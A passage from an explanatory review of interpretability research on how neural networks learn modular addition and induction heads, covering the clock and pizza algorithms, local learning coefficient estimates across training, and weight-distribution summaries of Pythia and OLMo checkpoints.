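*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method described above the clock. It also reports a second method, the pizza, in which a network uses the same circles but averages the two positions instead of adding their angles.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and the average of their positions is (0.25, 0.07). 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their average is (−0.93, −0.25). These two averages are on opposite sides of the centre, on a line that also contains the average of every other pair with this sum. A network can therefore find the answer by identifying the line and ignoring which side of the centre the average is on. This takes an absolute value, which two ReLU units can compute, instead of a multiplication.

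On a single circle, the pizza can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers, because their averages all fall at the centre. This happens with 1 and 7 and with 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Pairs that are nearly opposite are also hard to tell apart. At a given frequency, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos((A − B)/2)|, which is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. Networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

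Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, a standard one and one whose attention was constant, so that it could only add the two embeddings. In the constant-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers, as the pizza algorithm predicts. This dependence was much weaker in the standard network. When they kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network's embedding matrix, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. That network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

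They then varied the strength of attention gradually between the two designs. Networks switched from the pizza to the clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers passed their strict test for circular embeddings. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these to be analysed in future work.

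*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect circles. It argues that if a network has learned that order and grouping don't matter in addition, its embeddings should form a closed loop, which may wind through many dimensions. Some of the complicated curves might be such loops, but the lines are harder to reconcile with this argument.

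### Whether the clock exists in practice

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They ran a PCA on the total inputs to all the hidden units that share a frequency, so they analysed internal states rather than weights. Their examples included two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one clock and one pizza. In both, two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and the points filled a disc, as expected from averaging, whereas the clock algorithm should place them only on the rim.

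Across hundreds of training runs, the relation between the waves for the two inputs was also nearly the same in networks with standard and constant attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A fourth type of network, which receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, produced a doughnut-shaped surface. Because the disc is a flattened version of this surface, the researchers regard all the networks as using one family of representations.

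The evidence is strong for the first hidden layer, but the outputs still seem to differ. If the pizza's distance factor were fully present, a single wave in a + b could explain at most 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the variance along each output direction. Nanda and colleagues found 93 to 98 per cent in their standard transformer, so the distance between the two numbers must have affected its outputs less than the pizza formula implies. Networks that start from the same disc can apparently correct for distance to different degrees.

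### One algorithm or several

The dispute matters beyond arithmetic because it bears on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar solutions. If the hypothesis is true, explaining one network helps to explain others, but if it fails even for modular addition, researchers may have to analyse each new network from scratch.

Work on other operations has produced a similar disagreement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the clock's method to groups, a class of operations that includes modular addition and combining permutations. All the networks it studied used a variant of one algorithm, but they learned different components of it, and sometimes learned the same components in a different order. The paper therefore found evidence for weak but not strong universality.

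*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reached a different conclusion about permutations. It examined networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). Cosets are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides, like the hours 1, 4, 7 and 10, which all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Power and colleagues had already seen clusters of this kind in the output weights of a network trained on permutations.

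McCracken and colleagues propose a description that covers both cases. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For instance, 59 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 7 when divided by 13. Each remainder picks out one coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the answer is the number that the cosets share.

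A prime number such as 113 cannot be split in this way, so they define approximate cosets. At a frequency of 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so a hidden unit that responds to 58 also responds to 50 and 66. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different neighbourhood, and together the frequencies leave one number.

If this description is right, the number of frequencies a network needs in its weights should grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for a 113-hour clock, four random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer leads every other by more than 0.4. The transformer used five. McCracken and colleagues also trained their own networks on clocks of very different sizes, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

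The prediction applies to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Simpler networks tend to learn every frequency, and the one He and colleagues studied used all 11 that are possible with 23 numbers. The waves also appear in harder tasks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), where the task combines modular addition with assigning values to variables, the totals reaching one hidden unit almost exactly matched a theoretical wave pattern with a frequency of 11.

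Much of the disagreement is about how detailed a description has to be before it counts as an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their proposal to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. At that level of detail, the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. Predicting which pairs a network will get wrong after losing a circle requires the more detailed description, because only the pizza has particular trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

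## Language models examined across training checkpoints

Researchers could search the weights of modular addition networks for an algorithm they already understood, but nobody has a comparable description of what a language model must compute to predict the next word of any text. Researchers who follow language models through training have instead calculated summaries of the weights at each checkpoint, or studied small models in which they understand one mechanism well.

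### Public checkpoints and unreadable weights

Most developers of language models release only the finished weights, if any. Pythia, a family of models from 2023, also includes checkpoints saved during training. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) analysed Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each had trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Pile, a large collection of text. The checkpoints include step 0, before any training, which provides the untrained control that the NETtalk papers lacked.

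OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is another such series. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026), the institute published 267 checkpoints for one model with about a billion weights. People who cannot afford to train such a model can use either series to see when a feature appeared and to test one another's claims on the same weights.

Researchers cannot read a language model's weights one by one, as Rumelhart and colleagues did with the symmetry detector. At one weight per second, reading a single checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion weights would take 44 years. Most individual weights in a transformer also have no fixed meaning, so even unlimited time would not be enough.

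At each token, an attention head computes a query, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with a key for every token so far. It then copies information forward from the tokens whose keys match best. The query and key weight matrices affect the match only through their product. As in Saxe and colleagues' linear network, many pairs of matrices have the same product, though fewer pairs are interchangeable in models that build word positions into the queries and keys. Almost every entry in both matrices could therefore change without affecting what the head does.

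### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a phrase that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story introduces someone as "Tova Lindqvist" and later reaches "Tova" again. A reader would expect "Lindqvist" next, even if the name never appeared in the training data and so couldn't be predicted from statistics about which word usually follows which.

Two heads in successive layers can make this prediction. This description treats each name as one token for simplicity. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about the token there. The state at "Lindqvist" then also encodes that "Tova" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Tova" attends to "Lindqvist", because the state there encodes a preceding "Tova", and raises that token's score as the next word. The second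 head needs the output of the first, so a one-layer transformer cannot use this method.

Researchers often measure in-context learning, a model's use of the text it is given, by how much better the model predicts tokens late in a passage than early ones. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises a 2022 study in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers. In every model with more than one layer, the advantage on late tokens rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms, and an advantage of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high late in the passage as early in it. Induction heads formed during the same period.

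### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked induction heads as they formed in a much smaller model. It had about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads, without the layers of hidden units that usually come between them. They trained it on part of the Pile. To divide the training into stages, they estimated a single number, the local learning coefficient (LLC), at each checkpoint. Kendiukhov uses the term "developmental interpretability" for this kind of research into how a network's mechanisms form during training.

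The LLC measures how freely the weights can move without making the loss noticeably worse. Around a minimum w\*, consider all nearby settings whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this region. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant. (Some minima add a logarithmic factor.) A low LLC means that the region shrinks slowly, because many changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same.

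| Loss near a minimum at (0, 0) | LLC | Volume left after halving the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 50% |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | ½ | 71% |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | ½ | 71% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | ¼ | 84% |

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, a direction in which it rises as a square adds ½ to the LLC, one in which it rises as a fourth power adds ¼, and one that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Steepness doesn't matter, so 100w₁² also adds ½. In the linear network, a mode's strength is the product c₁c₂, and the loss (c₁c₂ − s)² stays at zero if c₁ grows while c₂ shrinks enough to keep the product equal to s. The two weights together therefore have an LLC of ½ instead of 1.

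Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates do not alter the LLC. Reordering a network's hidden units or flipping their signs, which complicates comparisons of raw weights, therefore leaves its LLC the same.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC from the loss at random settings near the checkpoint:

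λ̂ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w\*).

To find the nearby settings, a sampler takes many small steps that combine a push downhill, random noise and a pull back towards w\*. It visits a setting w with a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w\*‖²),

where L is the loss, n is the number of examples, β sets how strongly the loss guides the sampler, and γ is the strength of the pull. If the noise easily carries the weights to other settings with nearly the same loss, the average stays close to the loss at w\* and the estimate is low.

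A single weight with loss w² shows that the formula works. Without the pull, the average of w² over the sampled values of w is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½. The same calculation for a loss of w⁴ gives ¼.

### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and looked for plateaus, where the curve briefly stopped rising or falling. They used these plateaus as boundaries between stages, then looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention heads during each stage.

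| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three and four tokens and began to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| after 17,000 | No significant change found |

At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible for a model that sees only the current token. To find out when the model began to use positions, Hoogland and colleagues set the weights that encode position to zero at successive checkpoints and measured the loss. This began to raise the loss noticeably during the second stage.

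They also found that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage. The directions in which the first-layer heads wrote information increasingly matched those from which the second-layer heads read it. This happened before any measurable change in the model's answers, as in the balance-scale and modular-addition networks, and before any change in its attention patterns.

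Unlike Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, the LLC does not require an analyst to know what the network will learn. But it shows only that something is changing, and the descriptions in the table come from separate measurements.

The stages also match the behavioural changes less closely than the table suggests. The previous-token heads kept developing through the third and fourth stages. Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after they had set the boundaries, and a long period of early training is likely to contain some change wherever the boundaries fall. A useful control, suggested by Guan's comparison with blocks of equal length, would be to divide the run into equal parts on the same logarithmic time scale. If those parts matched the behavioural changes as well as the plateaus do, the plateaus would add little information.

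### Why a falling LLC is hard to explain

The reason for expecting stages comes from Bayesian statistics, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. For large n, the preferred region is approximately the one with the smallest value of

nL + λ ln n.

A region with a low LLC can be favored when there are few examples, even if its loss is higher. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 20. The first is favored up to about 647 examples. At the switch to the second, the loss falls and the LLC rises in a single jump.

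Gradient descent does not weigh all possible settings in this way, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the theory only as an analogy. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the estimated LLC as jumping at discrete moments when new internal structure forms. In the two-layer model, the changes were more gradual, and each of the first four stages lasted between 900 and 8,500 steps.

In the third stage, the LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming, although the example above predicts a rise. A fall could still lower the Bayesian quantity if the loss stayed the same, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full theoretical account is missing. Saxe and colleagues' theory does not explain the fall either, because in it a network's solutions only become more complex.

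A second transformer in the same study had about 50,000 weights. Each of its training sequences contained examples of a different linear rule, which the network had to work out from them. At first it predicted zero for everything, the best guess without using the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use them.

The LLC then fell sharply until step 320,000. The network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs. Meanwhile, many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's internal state before the output, went to zero. When one of these weights is zero, the weights that depend on that part of the state can change freely without affecting the output, which lowers the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the fall. They could test this by restoring only the zeroed weights to their earlier values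 and estimating the LLC again.

### How the settings affect the estimate

Lau and colleagues found the estimator accurate on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which theory gives the true LLC. The true value is usually unknown for other networks, so the analyst has to choose settings for the sampler by checking whether it behaves sensibly.

Hoogland and colleagues describe several ways that estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) can fail. If the sampler's steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, it does not settle in the time available. If the pull toward the starting weights is too weak, the sampler moves to a different solution with a lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) shows an example of this and concludes that the estimates are better for ranking solutions than for finding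 their exact LLCs. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail at earlier checkpoints, so tracking the LLC over training requires checking the settings at several checkpoints.

The pull creates a less obvious problem. In the two-layer model, nβ was 21.7 and γ was 100. With the pull included, the estimate for a single weight with loss aw² is nβa/(2nβa + γ), which gives the following values.

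| Loss | True LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1w² | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| w² | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 10w² | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 100w² | 0.5 | 0.49 |

Steepness doesn't affect the true LLC, but it strongly affects this estimate because the pull keeps the sampler from exploring shallow directions. If training made some shallow directions steeper, the estimated LLC would rise even if the true one stayed the same. Some of the rises and falls that marked the stages may therefore reflect changes in steepness. But steepness probably doesn't explain all of them, since Hoogland and colleagues measured it directly in the regression network and found no clear stage boundaries.

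Other studies confirm that settings do not carry over easily. The experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings taken from another network gave an LLC of 157 ± 57 for a network that had gone through grokking. The estimate for one block of that network's weights varied much less, at 147 ± 2, but the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

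Computing time also limits the method. Estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of the two-layer model took about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor, although the model is several hundred times smaller than Pythia-1.4B.

### Early weights predicted from word statistics

Another approach derives the early weights from the training text, much as Saxe and colleagues derived a linear network's weights from its table of items and properties. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) did this for attention-only transformers in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*. They kept the leading term of the gradient, which dominates while the weights are small.

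In their simplified transformer, each token has its own position in the network's internal lists of numbers, so a weight matrix is a table with one row and one column per token. If all the weights start at zero, the first training step changes only the output weights, because the error signal to every other matrix passes through weights that are still zero. The value weights, which determine what a head copies forward, begin to change in the second step, and the attention weights in the third. After s steps at learning rate η, the matrices are approximately

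output weights ≈ sη × B

value weights ≈ ½s(s − 1)η² × ΦᵀBᵀ

attention weights ≈ (a number proportional to η⁴) × Q.

B is a table of how often each token directly follows each other token, adjusted for chance. In children's stories, it links "red" to "truck" and "balloon". Φ records which tokens tend to occur anywhere before a given token, and in the same stories it links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". Q combines B and Φ to show which earlier tokens help predict the next one. Multiplying B by its own transpose gives a table that links words that follow similar words, such as "happy" and "sad".

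Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, trained on short children's stories. With a learning rate of 0.005, their theorem guarantees a close match between predicted and actual weights for only five steps. But the cosine between them never fell below 0.998 for all three kinds of matrix over 100 epochs, or 3,200 steps. With a learning rate ten times as high, it was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs.

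By then, however, this faster-learning model's loss had fallen only from 8.00, equivalent to guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210. The formulas therefore describe the weights of a model that is still poor at predicting text.

Im and colleagues also removed the predicted part of each matrix from this model and measured the loss.

| Part removed | Loss |
|---|---|
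| None | 5.35 |
| Attention weights, one layer at a time | 5.35–5.36 |
| Value weights, one layer at a time | 6.19–6.53 |
| Output weights | 8.29 |

The model's predictions clearly depended on the output and value weights. The attention weights also matched their formula closely, but removing the matching part made almost no difference, so weights can match a formula closely when they have hardly begun to affect behaviour. With a cosine above 0.7, the predicted part of the output weights accounts for about half or more of the matrix's squared size. Removing that much of an output matrix would probably do serious damage whatever pattern it contained, which makes the large effect weaker evidence that this particular pattern matters.

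### Comparing the formulas with Pythia-1.4B

Pythia-1.4B's weights cannot be compared directly in the same way, because its internal coordinates do not correspond to tokens and it has layers of hidden units between the attention layers. Im and colleagues therefore converted the weights into a table of tokens. They fed each token into the model by itself and recorded its embedding before and after every layer. For each layer, they multiplied the query and key weights, averaged the products over the heads, and used the embeddings to calculate how strongly each token would attend to every other token.

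They then calculated covariance matrices for these tables and for the tables predicted from text, and compared the two using cosine similarity. They made a similar comparison between the embeddings after each layer and the formula for the value weights. This comparison combines weights with activations and does not measure individual weights.

Early in training, the embeddings agreed strongly with the formula in all layers, and the averaged attention weights did in all but the first layer. Agreement declined as training continued, starting in the earlier layers. Im and colleagues also examined individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24. The heads in layer 2 were the last to resemble the formula. The heads in layer 13 were the first to diverge from one another, which suggests that specialisation begins in the middle of the network.

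These results suggest that a real language model starts from simple word statistics, as the two-layer model did in its first stage. But a cosine between covariance matrices is never negative, so chance alone would give a value above zero, and the released checkpoint at step 0 is a better baseline than zero. The text statistics came from a collection of web pages, and a second collection gave very similar results, so the agreement probably comes more from general properties of English than from details of Pythia's training data. Im and colleagues ran their removal test only on the small model, so it remains unclear how much Pythia's predictions depend on the part of its weights that fits the formulas.

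### What the sizes of the weights can locate

Ding's method needs no text at all. It ignores the sign of each weight and summarises the distribution of sizes in each matrix with a Weibull curve, in which the share of weights larger than x is

exp(−(x/s)^k).

The scale s measures how large the weights typically are, and the shape k measures how unequal they are. Ding leaves out the smallest and largest 10 per cent of the weights so that a few extreme ones don't distort the fit.

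Weights that start from a normal distribution have a k of about 1.20. At that value, a weight at the 90th percentile is about 13 times as large as one at the 10th, compared with about 47 times at a k of 0.8.

Across 12 finished models from seven families, the typical k of the feed-forward matrices, which lead into and out of the layers of hidden units, was between 1.186 and 1.204. In the five Pythia models, training changed the directions of these matrices greatly between step 0 and the end, but kept almost the same distribution of weight sizes.

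Such a summary can explain little, because shuffling all the weights within a matrix would leave k and s exactly the same but stop the network from working. Ding does not present either number as a predictor of performance.

The method can still show an analyst where to look. In Pythia-70m, the matrices had no unusual weights at step 1, but by step 5,000 one weight had reached about 1.0 in size, nearly ten times the 99th percentile. By the end of training it was 14 times the 99th percentile. In several Qwen models, the fits showed an unusual number of very small weights in the early layers. Ding examined one affected layer and traced many of these weights to particular hidden units whose weights were small throughout. This narrowed the search from billions of weights to a few units but did not explain why training had suppressed them.

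The query and key matrices changed shape more. In OLMo-1-7B, k fell below 1.0 for at least one of these matrices in layers 7 to 28 of 32. Typical values of k were between 0.76 and 0.99 in the two OLMo models and between 1.10 and 1.16 in five models whose heads share keys. Ding suggests that sharing may limit how far individual heads can specialise. But both models without sharing come from the same developer, so another feature of their training could explain the difference.

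The value of k is also an imperfect sign of what a head does. Rotating the query and key matrices together can leave their product, and so the head's behaviour, unchanged, but it mixes the entries of each matrix, which would tend to bring k back towards 1.20. A low k therefore depends partly on the coordinates in which the model stores its queries and keys. These may reflect the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, because common optimisers adjust the step size separately for each weight. Ding lists the optimiser among several possible causes but does not test them separately.

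### Changes that follow the learning rate

Training runs for language models usually raise the learning rate at the start and then lower it gradually. A statistic that changes when the learning rate does may reflect this schedule rather than anything the model is learning.

Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier at several learning rates. Higher rates gave lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images, as did smaller batches and higher momentum. If the learning rate varies during a run, a change in the LLC could therefore come from the learning rate schedule. The experiment shows that changing the training can change both the LLC and performance, but it does not show that one causes the other.

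Ding found a related pattern in Pythia's attention output weights. In the 70-million-parameter model, the weights' typical size peaked near step 10,000 and then fell by 46 per cent as the learning rate declined. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was still rising at the end of training.

Weight decay may explain part of the difference. At each step, it removes a fraction of each weight equal to the learning rate times a fixed coefficient. If the learning rate had stayed at its peak for the whole run, decay alone would have shrunk the weights to 24 per cent of their starting size in the small model and to 84 per cent in the large one. The two models also differ in width, depth and starting weights, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of decay.

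Ashoff and Rodu analysed OLMo's embeddings instead of its weights and faced the same difficulty. They chose 30 of the 267 checkpoints and recorded the model's embedding of one word in each of 358 dictionary examples, such as "break" in "he finally got his big break". They compared the overall arrangement of these points between checkpoints, using a method that records how clusters and loops form as one connects points farther and farther apart. The result does not depend on the coordinates, so rotations do not affect it.

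During the first and main stage of training, the arrangement moved away from the untrained model's, but unevenly from one checkpoint to the next. In the second stage, the developers reduced the learning rate steadily to zero, and the arrangement stabilized. Ashoff and Rodu interpret the first stage as exploration and the second as more focused learning.

But the weights can hardly change when the learning rate is near zero, so the embeddings would settle regardless of what the model was learning. Continuing the second stage on the same data at a constant learning rate would distinguish between the two explanations.

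The developers ran the second stage three times from the same checkpoint and averaged the resulting weights to make the final model. Averaging probably works here, unlike with the two exclusive-or networks, because the units had the same roles at the start of all three runs and the weights did not change enough for units to swap roles.

### Testing what causes a change in behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from very few training runs. Hoogland and colleagues based their detailed description on one run for each of their two networks. They found similar stage boundaries with other seeds, but warn that different data or architectures may lead to different stages. Im and colleagues followed a single large model, and Ding followed one run for each size of Pythia. Success varied between seeds in the symmetry and counting networks, so a single run cannot show whether the timing of a change is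 typical.

Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to show that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour. The question may need rephrasing, because altering the LLC requires altering the weights, which determine the behaviour. Preventing a particular mechanism from forming would be more informative. Barez and colleagues treat such interventions as a separate topic from tests on finished circuits. Removing a head from a trained model shows whether the model uses it, but not whether later learning depends on it, which researchers can test by preventing the head from forming.

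Olsson and colleagues came close to such an experiment when they compared architectures. One-layer transformers cannot form the two-step induction circuit, and the abrupt improvement occurred only in models with more layers. This supports the link between induction heads and in-context learning, although a second layer also makes other computations possible.

A more precise experiment would be to train the two-layer model normally but block attention to the previous token in the first layer. If the model still learned common word pairs but did not develop induction heads or in-context learning, it would be much clearer that both depend on previous-token heads. Estimating the LLC throughout the same run would also show whether its fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500 depends on those heads forming.
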